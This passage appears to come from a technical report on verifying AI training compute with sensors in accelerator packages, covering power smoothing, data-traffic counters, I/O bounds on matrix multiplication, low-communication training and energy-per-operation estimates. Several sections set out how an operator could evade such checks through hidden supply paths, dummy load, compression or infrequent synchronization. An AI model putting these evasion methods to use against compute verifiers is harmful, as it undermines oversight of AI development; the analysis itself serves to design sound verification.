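Controller oscillations should distort the power reading less in a large facility. Synchronized training swings grow in proportion to the number of cards, N, while oscillations from independent controllers should grow only as √N. With 10,000 cards, the training signal grows 10,000-fold and the controller signal 100-fold. A sensor in one package lacks this advantage, and the training signal it measures may also be weak. On a lone A100, which has no other cards to wait for, the rhythm of training changed a draw of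 about 370 W by only a few watts.

Kimpson and colleagues suggest that verifiers keep a list of known hardware oscillations for each facility, as gravitational-wave observatories do for their instruments. But an operator who knew the list could set its training rhythm to a listed frequency.

### Power smoothing in data centres

When thousands of accelerators train one model, they work in lockstep, and none can start the next step until all have exchanged gradients. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that a GPU can draw close to its rated power while it computes and close to its idle power while it communicates. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives a swing of 667 W for each H100, or 66.7 MW for 100,000 GPUs. The per-GPU figure is the difference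 between 700 W at full load and about 100 W at idle, divided by a power-supply efficiency of 90%.

Most of this variation falls between 0.2 and 3 Hz, a range that includes natural frequencies of long transmission lines and neighbouring generators. A load that swings at one of those frequencies can make the grid oscillate. In January 2019, an unstable power-plant unit in Florida was a roughly 200 MW source of oscillations, which stopped only when the unit went out of service. Utilities may therefore limit how far and how fast a data centre's power draw can change.

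One remedy is dummy load, extra calculations that keep a GPU busy while the real job waits. Choukse and colleagues' program, Firefly, reads the GPU's power data every millisecond and fills the gaps with matrix multiplications. It could raise the draw to the GPU's rated power and slowed the real job by less than 5%. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a similar program that draws up to 800 W and eliminated the training pulses on a region-scale cluster. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another software method, which uses a millisecond-scale signal of GPU activity. A count of executed operations should include dummy multiplications, even though they don't contribute to training.

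The GPU in NVIDIA's GB200 has built-in power smoothing. The operator sets how fast power may rise or fall, a floor during jobs, and a delay before power drops when work stops. Choukse and colleagues tested a floor of 65% of rated power on GB200 hardware with an artificial load. They also simulated a 90% floor on the power record of a real training job, which raised its energy use by 10.5%. The floor can be set no higher than 90%, and short peaks can reach at least 110%, so the draw can still vary by 20% of rated power.

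The later GB300 NVL72 rack adds energy storage. According to NVIDIA's *How New GB300 NVL72 Features Provide Steady Power for AI*, a power cap makes the power draw rise gradually when a job starts, and a "burner" mode keeps the GPU dissipating power if the job stops suddenly. During the job, capacitors in the rack's power supplies charge when the GPUs draw little power and discharge when the GPUs draw a lot. The capacitors hold 65 joules per GPU and take up about half of each power supply's volume. In a test that trained a language model, the new power supplies reduced peak demand on the grid by 30%. Santiago Grijalva, an engineering professor quoted by Utility Dive, noted that these power supplies are limited to NVIDIA's high-end systems.

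A rough calculation shows how much 65 joules of storage can smooth a GPU's power draw. Suppose the draw falls by ΔP watts for part of each training step. If the compute phase takes up a fraction d of a step that lasts T seconds, keeping the input perfectly flat requires a store of d(1 − d)·ΔP·T joules. With a 600 W swing, a compute phase of 80% and one step per second, that is 0.8 × 0.2 × 600 × 1 = 96 joules. With the same swing and compute fraction, 65 joules could flatten the draw completely only at about 1.5 steps per second or faster. In slower training, a meter upstream of the rack could still detect some of the variation in power during each step, unless the operator added dummy load or a larger store.

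### What the sensor's position changes

Apart from losses, the power entering an energy store equals the power leaving it plus the power charging it. The input can therefore stay flat while the output swings. A facility meter measures the input, and a sensor between the store and the compute die measures the output.

NVIDIA has measured both the input and output of a rack's power shelf. According to the figure descriptions in the Chinese edition of its post *新的 GB300 NVL72 功能如何为 AI 提供稳定的动力*, the new power supplies smoothed the incoming alternating current, while the direct current going out to the computers kept the same pattern of spikes. A security die would be downstream of the power shelf and closer to the compute die, where the swings originate, so its sensor should record at least as much of them. This is an inference from the sensor's position in the circuit.

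Dummy load is different because the GPU itself uses the power. The extra current passes through the facility meter, the rack's power supplies and the package, so it fills in the dips in all three readings. The last column of the table assumes that the security die measures the rail that feeds the dummy load.

| Smoothing method | Where the power goes | Meter upstream of the rack | Sensor in the package (inferred) |
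|---|---|---|---|
| Storage in the rack | Into capacitors and back out | Flat or reduced swings | Full swings |
| Software dummy load | Extra calculations on the compute die | Flat or reduced swings | Flat or reduced swings, perhaps with brief gaps |
| Power floor or burner | Heat in the GPU | Reduced swings | Reduced swings |
| Power cap at start-up | The GPU draws less | Gradual rise | Gradual rise |

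Dummy load takes time to react, so there can be a brief gap between the end of real work and the start of dummy work. Firefly checks activity once a millisecond, so a sensor that responds within microseconds might detect this gap. Dummy multiplications on a small set of numbers would also use little memory power, and a separate sensor on the memory's power rail might detect this. No published work has tested either idea inside a chip package.

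Energy storage can also be worked around without a security die. Kimpson and colleagues propose a second meter, either between the storage and the accelerators or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training. They have not tested either placement. If the storage is inside the rack, as in the GB300, the meter has to be inside the rack too.

### Deliberate interference

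Kimpson and colleagues assume that the operator cannot tamper with the facility meter, and Kimpson assumes the same about the cable probe. Their detection rates therefore do not cover an operator who leaves the sensor intact but changes the circuit around it.

The reading is too low if current reaches the compute die by a path the sensor does not cover. This can happen without bad intent. Gargiulo and Kulp's probe, for instance, was around the H200's power cables, so it did not measure any current supplied through the card's slot. In a package with many power contacts, a verifier would need to know that the sensor covers all of them.

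A verifier can check the security die's total against a board or rack meter, after allowing for losses. Yang and colleagues' comparison of built-in readings with an external meter shows that this works on cards that haven't been tampered with, but a 5% calibration error could hide 50 W on a 1,000 W accelerator. A rack meter also includes everything else in the server. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports measurements from rack equipment for a server with eight H100s. The server drew 7.97 kW during a stress test of the GPUs, and 8.43 kW when the test also covered the CPUs and their memory. The 460 W difference equals 58 W per GPU, so a verifier would have to measure the rest of the server separately to find a hidden supply of that size. The study also collected the GPUs' own power readings but did not report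 how well they agreed with the rack measurements.

Measuring heat provides a check on the power reading that does not depend on the electrical path. In a liquid-cooled accelerator, the heat the coolant removes equals its mass flow times its heat capacity times its rise in temperature. One litre of water a minute carries away about 70 W per degree, so 1,000 W warms it by about 14 degrees, and another 100 W from a supply path the sensors do not cover would add 1.4 degrees. The verifier would need trusted thermometers and a trusted flow meter, and would have to account for heat that leaves by other routes. None of the power experiments described above included this check.

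A verifier could also run a known workload and check that the reading rises by the expected amount. Kimpson demonstrated a related test on the H200, using known training to check the detector rather than the sensor's coverage. A working detector flagged all of the training, while one with a badly set threshold flagged only 0.17%, which exposed the fault. The test missed a subtler fault, which Kimpson introduced by adding 18 recordings of training to the 340 recordings of permitted work used to set the threshold. That detector still flagged more than 99.66% of ordinary training but missed all of the training in a run where training and inference shared the GPU. A test load therefore needs to resemble what the operator might hide. To reveal a hidden supply path, it would also have to run while that path was active, since an operator could switch the path off during inspections.

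Energy storage hidden between the sensor and the compute die would smooth the power record, just as rack storage does for a facility meter. It could not keep energy out of the measured total for long, because the store has to recharge through the sensor or by another path. Storing the 96 joules from the earlier example at 0.8 V would take 300 farads, even if the capacitors could empty completely, while those around a processor usually total a small fraction of a farad. Hiding millisecond changes would take far less capacitance. The self-test suggested for calibration, in which the security die switches a small known load on and off, might also reveal added capacitance. Monfared and colleagues ran similar experiments on an FPGA but did not test for hidden storage.

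Added load is harder to expose because it draws real current, so readings from the security die, the rack meter and the coolant would all match. Under a limit on operations, added load makes the operator look busier than it was, so it is useful mainly for hiding the rhythm of training or making a quiet period look like declared work. A verifier could require operators to declare their smoothing settings, then test whether the declared workload, run with those settings, reproduces the record. The GB200 also has a counter that tracks wear from its smoothing feature, which might help show how much power went to smoothing. But the counter is part of the GPU, so the verifier would first need a reason to trust it.

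## Measuring data traffic between dies and chips

Power readings show how heavily an accelerator is being used, but they are weak evidence of whether it is running alone or with thousands of others. Data traffic is better evidence of that. Traffic is also easier to measure than current, because a working digital counter does not drift. No known published study has tested a traffic sensor inside an accelerator package, so the evidence comes from simulations of other multi-die chips, a theorem about matrix multiplication, and training runs over slow connections.

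### The links and their speeds

The H100 figures in the table are the ones Petrie and Aarne use. The B200 is a later accelerator with two compute dies in one package, and its figures come from NVIDIA's specifications. The NVLink and PCI Express speeds are totals for both directions.

| Link | H100 | B200 | Main traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute die to memory stacks | About 3 TB/s | 8 TB/s | Weights and intermediate results |
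| Compute die to compute die | None | 10 TB/s | Data that the two dies share |
| Accelerator to accelerator (NVLink) | 900 GB/s | 1.8 TB/s | Gradients, and results from models split across accelerators |
| Accelerator to host (PCI Express) | 128 GB/s | 128 GB/s | Training data, prompts, answers and saved models |

Recent network cards handle up to 100 GB/s. Links inside the package are at least three times as fast as external links. Memory traffic depends on the arithmetic the chip is doing, while traffic on the external links depends more on whether accelerators are cooperating. To detect cooperation, a verifier would have to put a sensor on every external link, because the operator could send gradients over any link without one.

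### Relaying the traffic or counting it

Petrie and Aarne's interlock relays all traffic through the security hardware. The verifier could then treat the accelerator as a black box, and the operator could not easily route data around the interlock. But the relay has to keep up with the link, and may need a redesign whenever the link gets faster.

A small, simple die could hardly relay all the traffic on the memory link. A B200 has eight memory stacks with 1,024 data wires each, so a relay that received and resent everything would need more than 16,000 data connections. If the extra hop used 0.5 picojoules per bit, which is plausible for a short link between dies, relaying 8 TB/s would take 32 W. The same hop would take about 7 W for NVLink and 0.5 W for PCI Express. A delay of 20 nanoseconds would require another 160 kilobytes of data in flight to keep the memory link full. The same delay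 would hardly matter on a network connection, where messages already take microseconds.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of a link's traffic would take the equivalent of about 11% of an H100's computing power for the memory link, 3% for NVLink and 0.5% for PCI Express. Dedicated circuits could lower these figures. An interlock that only reads a buffer could leave the encryption to other circuits.

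Sending a byte count to the security die takes little bandwidth. A 64-bit total every millisecond amounts to 8 kilobytes a second, however fast the measured link is. It is harder to find a counter that the verifier can trust, because one on the compute die is no more trustworthy than the rest of that die. Petrie and Aarne list the memory stack as a possible location for security hardware, and a counter in the logic layer at the bottom of each stack would at least come from a different manufacturer. Alternatively, the security die could monitor the wires that carry memory commands. Each read or write command moves a fixed amount of data (32 bytes in the HBM3 generation), so counting commands gives the number of bytes without reading the data. However, the security die would have to count 250 billion commands a second at 8 TB/s, spread over many channels, and the extra wires might disturb the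 signals. Both ideas are inferences from how the memory works.

### Monitors in other multi-die chips

Hardware security researchers have simulated monitors that watch traffic between dies, mainly to stop a malicious die from reading or changing another's data. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf et al., 2020) puts the monitors in an active interposer, which contains logic as well as wiring. The design connects 64 small processor cores on four dies to four memory dies, and the monitors check each memory request against a list of permissions. In layout simulations, the monitors lengthened the slowest signal path by 1.1% and raised power by 13%, circuit area by 9% and total wire length by 33%, but they did not require a larger interposer.

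The simulated system drew about 0.3 W, so the 13% is a poor guide to the overhead in a 1,000 W accelerator. Much of the overhead came from storing and checking permissions, which a byte counter would not do. Nabeel and colleagues also considered putting a separate security chiplet on an ordinary interposer, but rejected that design because all traffic would have to pass through the chiplet. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (2019), an earlier description of the same architecture, raises the same concern about bandwidth.

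A later design checks the messages that keep the cores' caches consistent. It reduced the performance of a simulated 64-core processor by about 4% on average, according to *2.5D Root of Trust*, a review of this line of work by Williams, Nabeel and colleagues (2026). Each message entering the interposer passes through two extra processing stages, so programs that often fetch data from outside their caches slow down most. *Coherence Attacks and Countermeasures in Interposer-Based Systems* (2021) reports that the overhead falls as workloads grow. AI accelerators fetch data constantly but are built to do other work while they wait, so their slowdown could be higher or lower than 4%.

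Williams and colleagues object that a security chiplet can monitor only the traffic that the network between the dies sends it, and that a malicious die might use this limit to avoid detection. A verifier would therefore need to inspect the wiring as well as the security die.

Aghanoury and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, classed monitors as features limited by their connections rather than by their circuit area. Their 2025 study of security helper chiplets simulated an ordinary processor that had to wait two or eight clock cycles at certain events. They concluded that checks on frequent events should stay on the main chip, while checks on rare ones could move to a separate chiplet. Memory transfers are very frequent, so this result counts against a relay on the memory link, but not against a tap, because the accelerator never waits for a tap. In their cost model,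 the chiplet approach became cheaper than a single chip once a manufacturer planned more than six variants of a product. A later paper by Aghanoury, Swaroopa and colleagues, *Scalable Security Monitoring on Chiplet-Based Systems*, extends the idea to multiple monitors inside one package, which continuously observe traffic among processors, GPUs, accelerators and memory, and communicate over their own secure network.

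### What encryption leaves visible

Encryption hides a message's contents but not its length, timing or direction. AES-GCM, the common method that Petrie and Aarne propose, produces ciphertext as long as the original, plus a short tag for detecting changes. A counter therefore gives nearly the same total for encrypted traffic as for unencrypted traffic. On a network, the addresses that route each message also usually stay readable, so a sensor could record which machines exchange data. These details alone can reveal some of the operator's secrets.

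An operator can manipulate traffic measurements. Sending random data makes an idle accelerator look busy, and spreading an exchange over time removes bursts in traffic. Compression reduces the volume of data, and a verifier who cannot read the messages cannot tell how much the operator compressed them.

### From bytes to operations

A chip can do only a limited amount of matrix multiplication for each number it fetches, because it has limited room to keep numbers for reuse. Hong and Kung proved the first limit of this kind in 1981, using a game that Kwasniewski, Kabić and colleagues (2019) explain in *Red-Blue Pebbling Revisited*. Each arithmetic step is a point in a diagram, with arrows from the results it needs. A red pebble marks a result in fast on-chip memory, which has room for S results, and a blue pebble marks a result in slow memory. The player can compute a step only when all its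 inputs have red pebbles. The smallest number of loads and stores that completes the game is the least traffic the calculation can cause.

Smith, Lowery and colleagues (2017) found the exact leading term of the minimum data traffic in *A Tight I/O Lower Bound for Matrix Multiplication*. Multiplying an m × k matrix by a k × n matrix takes mnk multiply-adds. To do this and add the product to an existing matrix, a chip whose fast memory holds S elements must read at least 2mnk/√S − 2S elements. For large matrices, a chip that moves Q elements can therefore do at most about Q√S/2 multiply-adds.

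The proof divides the work into stretches in which the chip reads 2S elements. With the S elements already stored, it has at most 3S to work with. A geometric inequality limits the number of different multiply-adds to the square root of the product of the numbers of elements from each of the three matrices. That product is largest when each matrix has S elements, so the chip can do at most S√S multiply-adds for 2S reads, or √S/2 per read. A chip can come close to this limit by storing a square block of the result while it fetches matching pieces of the two inputs.

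The A100's main cache holds 40 megabytes, or 20 million 16-bit numbers, and its memory link carries about 2 TB/s:

- Multiply-adds per element: √20,000,000 ÷ 2 ≈ 2,236
- Elements per second: 2 TB/s ÷ 2 bytes = 10^12
- Limit: 2,236 × 10^12 × 2 operations ≈ 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second

This limit is about 14 times the chip's 16-bit peak, so it is useful to a verifier only when traffic is below roughly 7% of the link's capacity, or 140 GB/s. A cautious verifier would also include the A100's registers and smaller memories, which roughly double the storage. This raises the limit to 21 times the peak, making it useful only when traffic is below about 5% of capacity.

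The theorem's conditions further weaken the limit against an operator who wants to hide work. The theorem does not cover small matrices that stay on the chip. Three matrices of 2,000 × 2,000 contain 12 million numbers, so an A100 could hold them on the chip and keep multiplying them at full speed with almost no memory traffic. Smith and colleagues also assume that the chip never computes the same product twice, but a dummy load can repeat one multiplication indefinitely. Both papers exclude methods like Strassen's, which use fewer multiplications, though Kwasniewski and colleagues note that these are usually slower in practice.

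Combining successive multiplications is a more serious exception, because ordinary language models do it. In attention, the step where a model compares each piece of text with the others, the chip multiplies two matrices and immediately uses the result in another multiplication. Efficient programs never send the intermediate result to memory, but the theorem's count depends on that result being read or written. Suppose 50,000 queries of 128 numbers each stay on the chip, along with their partial outputs. Each number that arrives from memory then takes part in 50,000 multiply-adds, 22 times the supposed limit. This happens only with very long texts, but a verifier could not rule out such texts from traffic alone.

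At the other extreme, a model generating text for one user uses each weight it fetches from memory in a single multiply-add. An A100 doing this at its full memory speed executes about 2 × 10^12 operations a second, or 0.6% of its peak. Heavy memory traffic can therefore accompany almost any amount of arithmetic. On NVIDIA's older V100, adding traffic readings did not improve an energy-based estimate of operations.

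Traffic on external links gives an even looser limit on compute. Kwasniewski and colleagues extend the bound to traffic between processors, where S is the accelerator's total storage capacity. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory holds 40 billion 16-bit numbers, which allows up to 100,000 multiply-adds per number received. At that ratio, the limit for even a 25 GB/s network connection would be about eight times the chip's peak rate. Traffic on these links is more useful for identifying the type of work than for limiting estimates of the amount.

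### Traffic in training and inference

In data-parallel training, each accelerator has a copy of the model and computes gradients from its own share of the data. The accelerators then average their gradients to keep the copies identical, commonly with a ring all-reduce. N accelerators form a ring, and each divides its G bytes of gradients into N pieces. In each of N − 1 rounds, every accelerator sends one piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values. Each accelerator then holds one fully summed piece, and another N − 1 rounds pass these pieces around the ring. Each accelerator therefore sends 2G(N − 1)/N bytes per training step, or nearly 2G when N is large, and receives the same amount.

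Take a model with 8 billion weights, 16-bit gradients and 64 A100s:

- Gradient size: 8 billion × 2 bytes = 16 GB
- Sent by each accelerator per step: 2 × 16 GB × 63/64 = 31.5 GB
- Arithmetic per step, with 16,384 tokens (pieces of text) per accelerator: 6 × 8 billion × 16,384 ≈ 7.9 × 10^14 operations
- Time per step at 40% of peak: about 6.3 seconds
- Average traffic: 31.5 GB ÷ 6.3 s = 5 GB/s each way

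The factor of 6 is two operations per weight in the forward pass and four in the backward pass.

For inference, the same model fits on one accelerator, so only prompts and answers need to cross the external links. At 2,000 tokens a second and 4 bytes per token, this traffic is 8 kilobytes a second, over 600,000 times less than in training. Loading the model transfers 16 GB, about the size of a set of gradients, but this happens once, while training sends gradients every few seconds.

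This difference is less clear for larger models. Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) is a language model with 72 billion weights in 80 layers, and it passes 8,192 numbers per token from layer to layer. If eight accelerators share each layer, they usually combine their partial results twice per layer. If they do this in a ring with 16-bit numbers, each accelerator sends about 4.6 megabytes per token. At 2,000 tokens a second, that is 9 GB/s, nearly twice the average in the training example. But this traffic stays within the group of eight, and only tokens need to leave it.

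Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to prevent training, not just detect it. They suggest fast links within a group of, for example, 128 chips, and a connection outside the group that is fast enough for text but too slow for gradients. The verifier would need physical access to the data centre but would not need to read the operator's code.

Any rule that treats heavy traffic as training can misclassify inference on mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. The experts are often on different accelerators, so inference sends every token's data out and back at each of these layers. With 60 layers, 8 experts per token and 7,000 16-bit numbers per message, that is about 13 megabytes per token, or 13 GB/s for an accelerator that handles 1,000 tokens a second. If the experts are spread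 over many servers, this traffic also crosses the network.

Timing may help to distinguish expert traffic from the gradient exchange in data-parallel training. Expert traffic comes in small bursts at every layer and rises and falls with the number of users, whereas data-parallel training adds a large exchange at every step. Training a mixture-of-experts model produces both, so a verifier would have to find the gradient exchange within the expert traffic. No published test inside a package shows how well that works.

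### Training that rarely communicates

All these comparisons assume that the accelerators exchange gradients at every step, but they don't have to. In 2023, Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, a method in which groups of accelerators train separately for H steps before they synchronize. Each group then calculates how its weights have changed since the last synchronization. The method averages these changes across the groups and uses the result to update a shared model, from which every group continues. This divides the total traffic between groups by H. In the original experiments, training with eight groups worked as well as ordinary training, with 500 times less communication.

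DiLoCo still sends everything in one large burst. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues, which makes the traffic harder to notice. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, also let each group work at its own speed. In their tests, eight groups exchanged one of 24 fragments at each step. They report that this used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of data-parallel training and gave similar results on models of up to 9 billion weights. A model with 5 billion weights averaged 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for ordinary training. After further training for chat, it scored lower on a test of knowledge (18.6% compared with 21.4%) but higher on mathematics.

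The Covenant-72B run reduced communication much further, with up to 20 participants connected over the internet, each with at least eight B200s. They synchronized every 30 steps and sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes, rounded to 2 bits each, which compressed each message more than 146-fold. Compression and less frequent synchronization together reduced the data each participant sent about 4,400-fold compared with sending full 32-bit gradients at every step. Communication took 70 seconds for every 20 minutes of computing, so the accelerators computed about 94.5% of the time.

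Lidin and colleagues give connection speeds of 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, which are hard to reconcile with the 70 seconds. By their compression settings, each contribution is about 2 GB, so downloading 19 of them at that download speed would take about ten minutes. The speeds may apply to each GPU rather than to each participant.

Covenant-72B was broadly competitive with Meta's Llama 2 70B, which had almost twice as much training data. It scored 67.1% against Llama's 65.6% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6% against 84.3% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The two models also used different data and training methods, so the scores do not isolate the effect of communicating less.

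Each participant sent about 1.6 megabytes a second on average and received about 29. Eight B200s serving 20,000 tokens of text a second would need only about 80 kilobytes a second, so a strict limit could distinguish training from serving text. But synchronizing every 500 steps instead of every 30 would cut the upload to about 95 kilobytes a second. Lidin and colleagues report that exchanging less often reduces quality somewhat, but an operator hiding a training run might accept that. A limit this strict would also block legitimate uses such as images and video.

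Distributed training runs are still small, which gives some protection for now. Covenant-72B, the largest such run when Lidin and colleagues reported it in March 2026, took about 5 × 10^23 operations, a twentieth of the European threshold. But *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) calls communication-efficient data-parallel training "effectively solved". Scher and Thiergart warn that distributed training may force verifiers to monitor even fairly small data centres.

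These methods mainly reduce traffic between groups of accelerators, so a sensor in the package can pick up traffic within a group that a sensor on the data centre's outside connection would miss. Training usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a 72-billion-weight model needs about 1.2 terabytes, roughly six times the memory of a B200. The accelerators in each Covenant-72B group therefore split the model between them and exchanged data over their local links at every step. A security die that monitored NVLink should detect this traffic, although inference on a split model can produce a similar volume. A model with 8 billion weights needs only about 128 GB and could train inside a single package, with almost no external traffic between exchanges with other groups. The security die would then have to rely on power and memory traffic to recognise training.

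## From energy to a count of operations

Every operation on the compute die uses energy, so a verifier can estimate the number of operations by dividing the measured energy by the energy per operation. However, Kimpson and colleagues found that the energy per operation varied about 25-fold on a single A100, mostly with the number format. If the verifier knows the format, the range narrows to a factor of two. The power and energy measurements used in this section come from sensors on the accelerator or its board. There is no known published calibration for a sensor inside the package.

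### The power model

The standard model of chip power, P = αCV²f + V·I_leak + P_fixed, has one term that depends on arithmetic, the switching power αCV²f. Suppose the chip completes N operations in each clock cycle. Its operation rate F is then N times the clock frequency f, so f = F/N. Replacing f in the switching term gives a straight line:

P = rF + P0, where r = α(C/N)V²

Here r is the energy per operation and P0 is the overhead power, which combines leakage and fixed power. The clock frequency cancels out of r because each operation switches the same circuits at any speed. Frequency affects r only through the voltage, which usually rises with frequency.

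Energies per operation are usually given in picojoules (pJ), or trillionths of a joule. A trillion operations a second at 1 pJ each take 1 W, so an A100 running at its 16-bit peak of 312 trillion would use 312 W at that price, plus overhead. Over a period of T seconds, the energy E is the sum of what the operations used and what the overhead used, which gives:

number of operations = (E − P0·T) / r

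In this formula, r is the extra energy that one more operation takes, averaged over all the operations executed. Kimpson and colleagues measured this marginal energy by adding matrix multiplications to a fixed 10-second window and recording how much the energy rose. For 16-bit multiplications of zeros, it was 0.77 pJ.

The alternative is to divide the total energy by the number of operations, which spreads the overhead across them. For the same multiplications, this gives about 0.39 pJ more per operation. A verifier who uses these figures should not subtract idle power first, because the figures already include it. They are accurate only if the accelerator is about as busy as it was during calibration.

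### What changes the energy per operation

To find the range of r, Kimpson and colleagues multiplied 2,048 × 2,048 matrices on an A100. Each multiplication takes a known number of operations, 2 × 2,048³, or about 17 billion. They read the energy from the chip's built-in counter and tested all 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of data and two memory arrangements.

The ratios in the table compare each factor's most energy-intensive setting with its least energy-intensive one. The ratios for the first three factors are medians of measurements that held the other two fixed. The last column is inferred from where the sensors would be.

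| Factor | Cheapest and most expensive setting | Ratio | Could a security die detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number format | 8-bit integers; 32-bit floating point | 13.5 | Not from power alone |
| Data values | All zeros; patterns that flip many bits | 1.88 | Not from power alone |
| Data movement | Data reused from the cache; data fetched from memory | 1.04 | Partly, from memory power or traffic |
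| Voltage | 10% below normal; 10% above | About 1.5, assumed | Yes, if it reads the supply voltage |

Number format matters most because a multiplier circuit for short numbers is much smaller than one for long numbers. The A100 also handles 8-bit and 16-bit formats in its tensor cores, circuits specialised for matrix multiplication, while full 32-bit arithmetic runs on general-purpose circuits at no more than 19.5 trillion operations a second. At that lower rate, the idle power of 63 to 96 W is spread over fewer operations. It adds at least 3 to 5 pJ to each 32-bit operation, but only 0.3 to 0.4 pJ to each 16-bit operation at the 247 trillion a second that Kimpson and colleagues achieved. Part of the 13.5-fold ratio is therefore due to the difference in speed.

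A circuit uses switching energy only when its bits change, so its energy use depends on the data values. If every number is zero, the inputs to the multipliers never change. At the other extreme, a checkerboard of two complementary bit patterns flips every input bit at each step. Ordinary random numbers used about as much energy as the checkerboard, so honest work is likely to be near the top of the range.

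A newer chip, from the Hopper generation that includes the H100, shows a similar effect. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that tensor-core instructions drew less than 200 W when the inputs were zeros and reached the card's 350 W limit when they were random. The card lowered its clock when it reached the limit, so energy per operation must have differed by at least as much as power did, a factor of 1.75.

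The small ratio for data movement applies only to work limited by arithmetic. Kimpson and colleagues compared one pair of matrices that fitted in the A100's 40 MB cache with eight pairs, used in rotation, that did not. Fetching the data added little because each number is used in 2,048 multiply-adds. They expect a much larger ratio when the chip spends most of its time waiting for memory.

*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) measured work of that kind by training language models at different batch sizes (the number of examples the chip processes at once). With a batch size of 128, an A100 averaged 28.1% of its peak operation rate and drew 307 W. With a batch size of one, it averaged 0.4% of its peak and still drew 189 W, so the total energy per operation was about 40 times as high. Much of that energy went to overhead that continued while the arithmetic circuits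 were idle.

A verifier who assumed efficient 16-bit multiplication would convert the 189 W to between 86 and 172 trillion operations a second, but the true rate was around 1 trillion. Text generation for a few users has the same problem. Enskat and Wiesner suggest adding a measure of memory traffic for such work. If the security die had either a sensor on the memory supply or a traffic counter, it might at least detect that the usual conversion does not apply.

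The voltage ratio is an assumption, but a security die might remove most of this uncertainty, since it would have to read the compute die's supply voltage anyway to measure power. The verifier could then scale r by the square of the measured voltage. Some error would remain because the voltage is slightly lower at the transistors than at the sensor.

Multiplying the three measured ratios gives 26.5, close to the 24.8-fold range between the combinations that use the least and most energy, out of the 60. Including the assumed voltage range would widen this to about 40-fold.

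### One accelerator for one day

Suppose an A100 averages 270 W for a day. The total-energy figures from Kimpson and colleagues then give:

- Energy: 270 W × 86,400 s = 23.3 MJ
- If all the work used 16-bit floating point, at 1.10 to 2.19 pJ per operation: about 1.1 to 2.1 × 10^19 operations
- If the format is unknown, at 0.786 to 19.5 pJ per operation: about 1.2 × 10^18 to 3.0 × 10^19 operations

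At its published peak, the A100 could execute 2.7 × 10^19 16-bit operations in a day. If the verifier knows the number format, the energy record therefore shows that the chip ran at between 39% and 79% of that peak. The lower end is more likely if the data were ordinary, but the verifier would need evidence of that, because an operator can use the remaining uncertainty to hide work.

For comparison, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow an error of up to 30% in developers' own reported estimates of training compute. The 16-bit range extends about 33% on either side of its midpoint, so this method would narrowly miss that standard even with the format known.

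Idle time adds another error. An accelerator that draws 400 W for 60% of the day and idles at 75 W for the rest averages 270 W. It uses 2.6 MJ while idle, so dividing the day's total energy by the energy per operation measured on a busy chip would overstate the number of operations by 12.5%. Readings every second would let the verifier treat the idle periods separately.

Real models also use more energy per operation than isolated matrix multiplications. Kimpson and colleagues ran one layer of Pythia-6.9B, an open language model, on real text. They converted its main multiplications to 8-bit integers and left the attention step at 16 bits. The marginal energy was 2.54 or 3.21 pJ per operation, depending on the shape of the input, compared with 0.53 pJ for 8-bit multiplications of zeros. If the accelerator in the example had run this layer all day, its energy use minus overhead would correspond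 to only about 5 to 7 × 10^18 operations. A verifier would therefore do better to calibrate on complete models that resemble the declared work.

### Tests on cooperative training runs

Enskat and Wiesner tested the straight-line model on almost 3,000 training runs across six GPU models. With one line per GPU model, the average error in predicted power ranged from 3.5% to 13.7%. When they fitted a separate line for each number format and batch size, the error fell to about 1%, but they measured it on the runs they had used to fit the lines.

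These are errors in predicting power from operations, and the error grows when a verifier estimates operations from power. On the A100, the single line had an average error of 11%, or about 34 W at a draw of 307 W. Each additional percentage point of utilization added 4.49 W, so an error of 34 W corresponds to 7.5 percentage points. For a run at 28.1% of peak, the estimated number of operations would be wrong by about 27%. The error grows because much of the power is overhead, which does not go toward operations.

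Two prototype estimators from 2026 go in the direction that a verifier needs. A single developer built both and tested them on training runs that made no attempt to mislead them. The fuller version uses this formula:

trillions of operations = (E_net − a·M − b·L − P_job·t) / e

E_net is the energy used above the idle level, M is the data moved to and from memory, L is the data sent between GPUs over NVLink, and t is the duration of the run. The other four terms are constants that the developer fitted to runs with known operation counts: a is the energy per terabyte of memory traffic, b is the energy per terabyte of NVLink traffic, P_job is the extra overhead power of an active job, and e is the energy per trillion operations.

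The first test used a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a built-in GPU and a power limit of 25 W. It has no NVLink, so the formula had no L term. The test covered 21 training workloads, all using 32-bit numbers. In each of 200 random splits, the developer fitted the constants to 14 workloads and used them to estimate the other seven. The mean absolute error was 4.5%, but 59% of the splits contained at least one workload with an error above 10%.

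In the second test, the developer ran 88 workloads in a 16-bit format, ten times each, on two V100 data-centre GPUs connected by NVLink. The developer again tested the estimator on workloads it had not been fitted to.

| Estimator on two V100s | Median absolute error |
|---|---|
| Formula with power, memory activity and NVLink traffic | 15.1% |
| Formula with power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Formula with power alone | 12.9% |
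| Small neural network | 10.4% |

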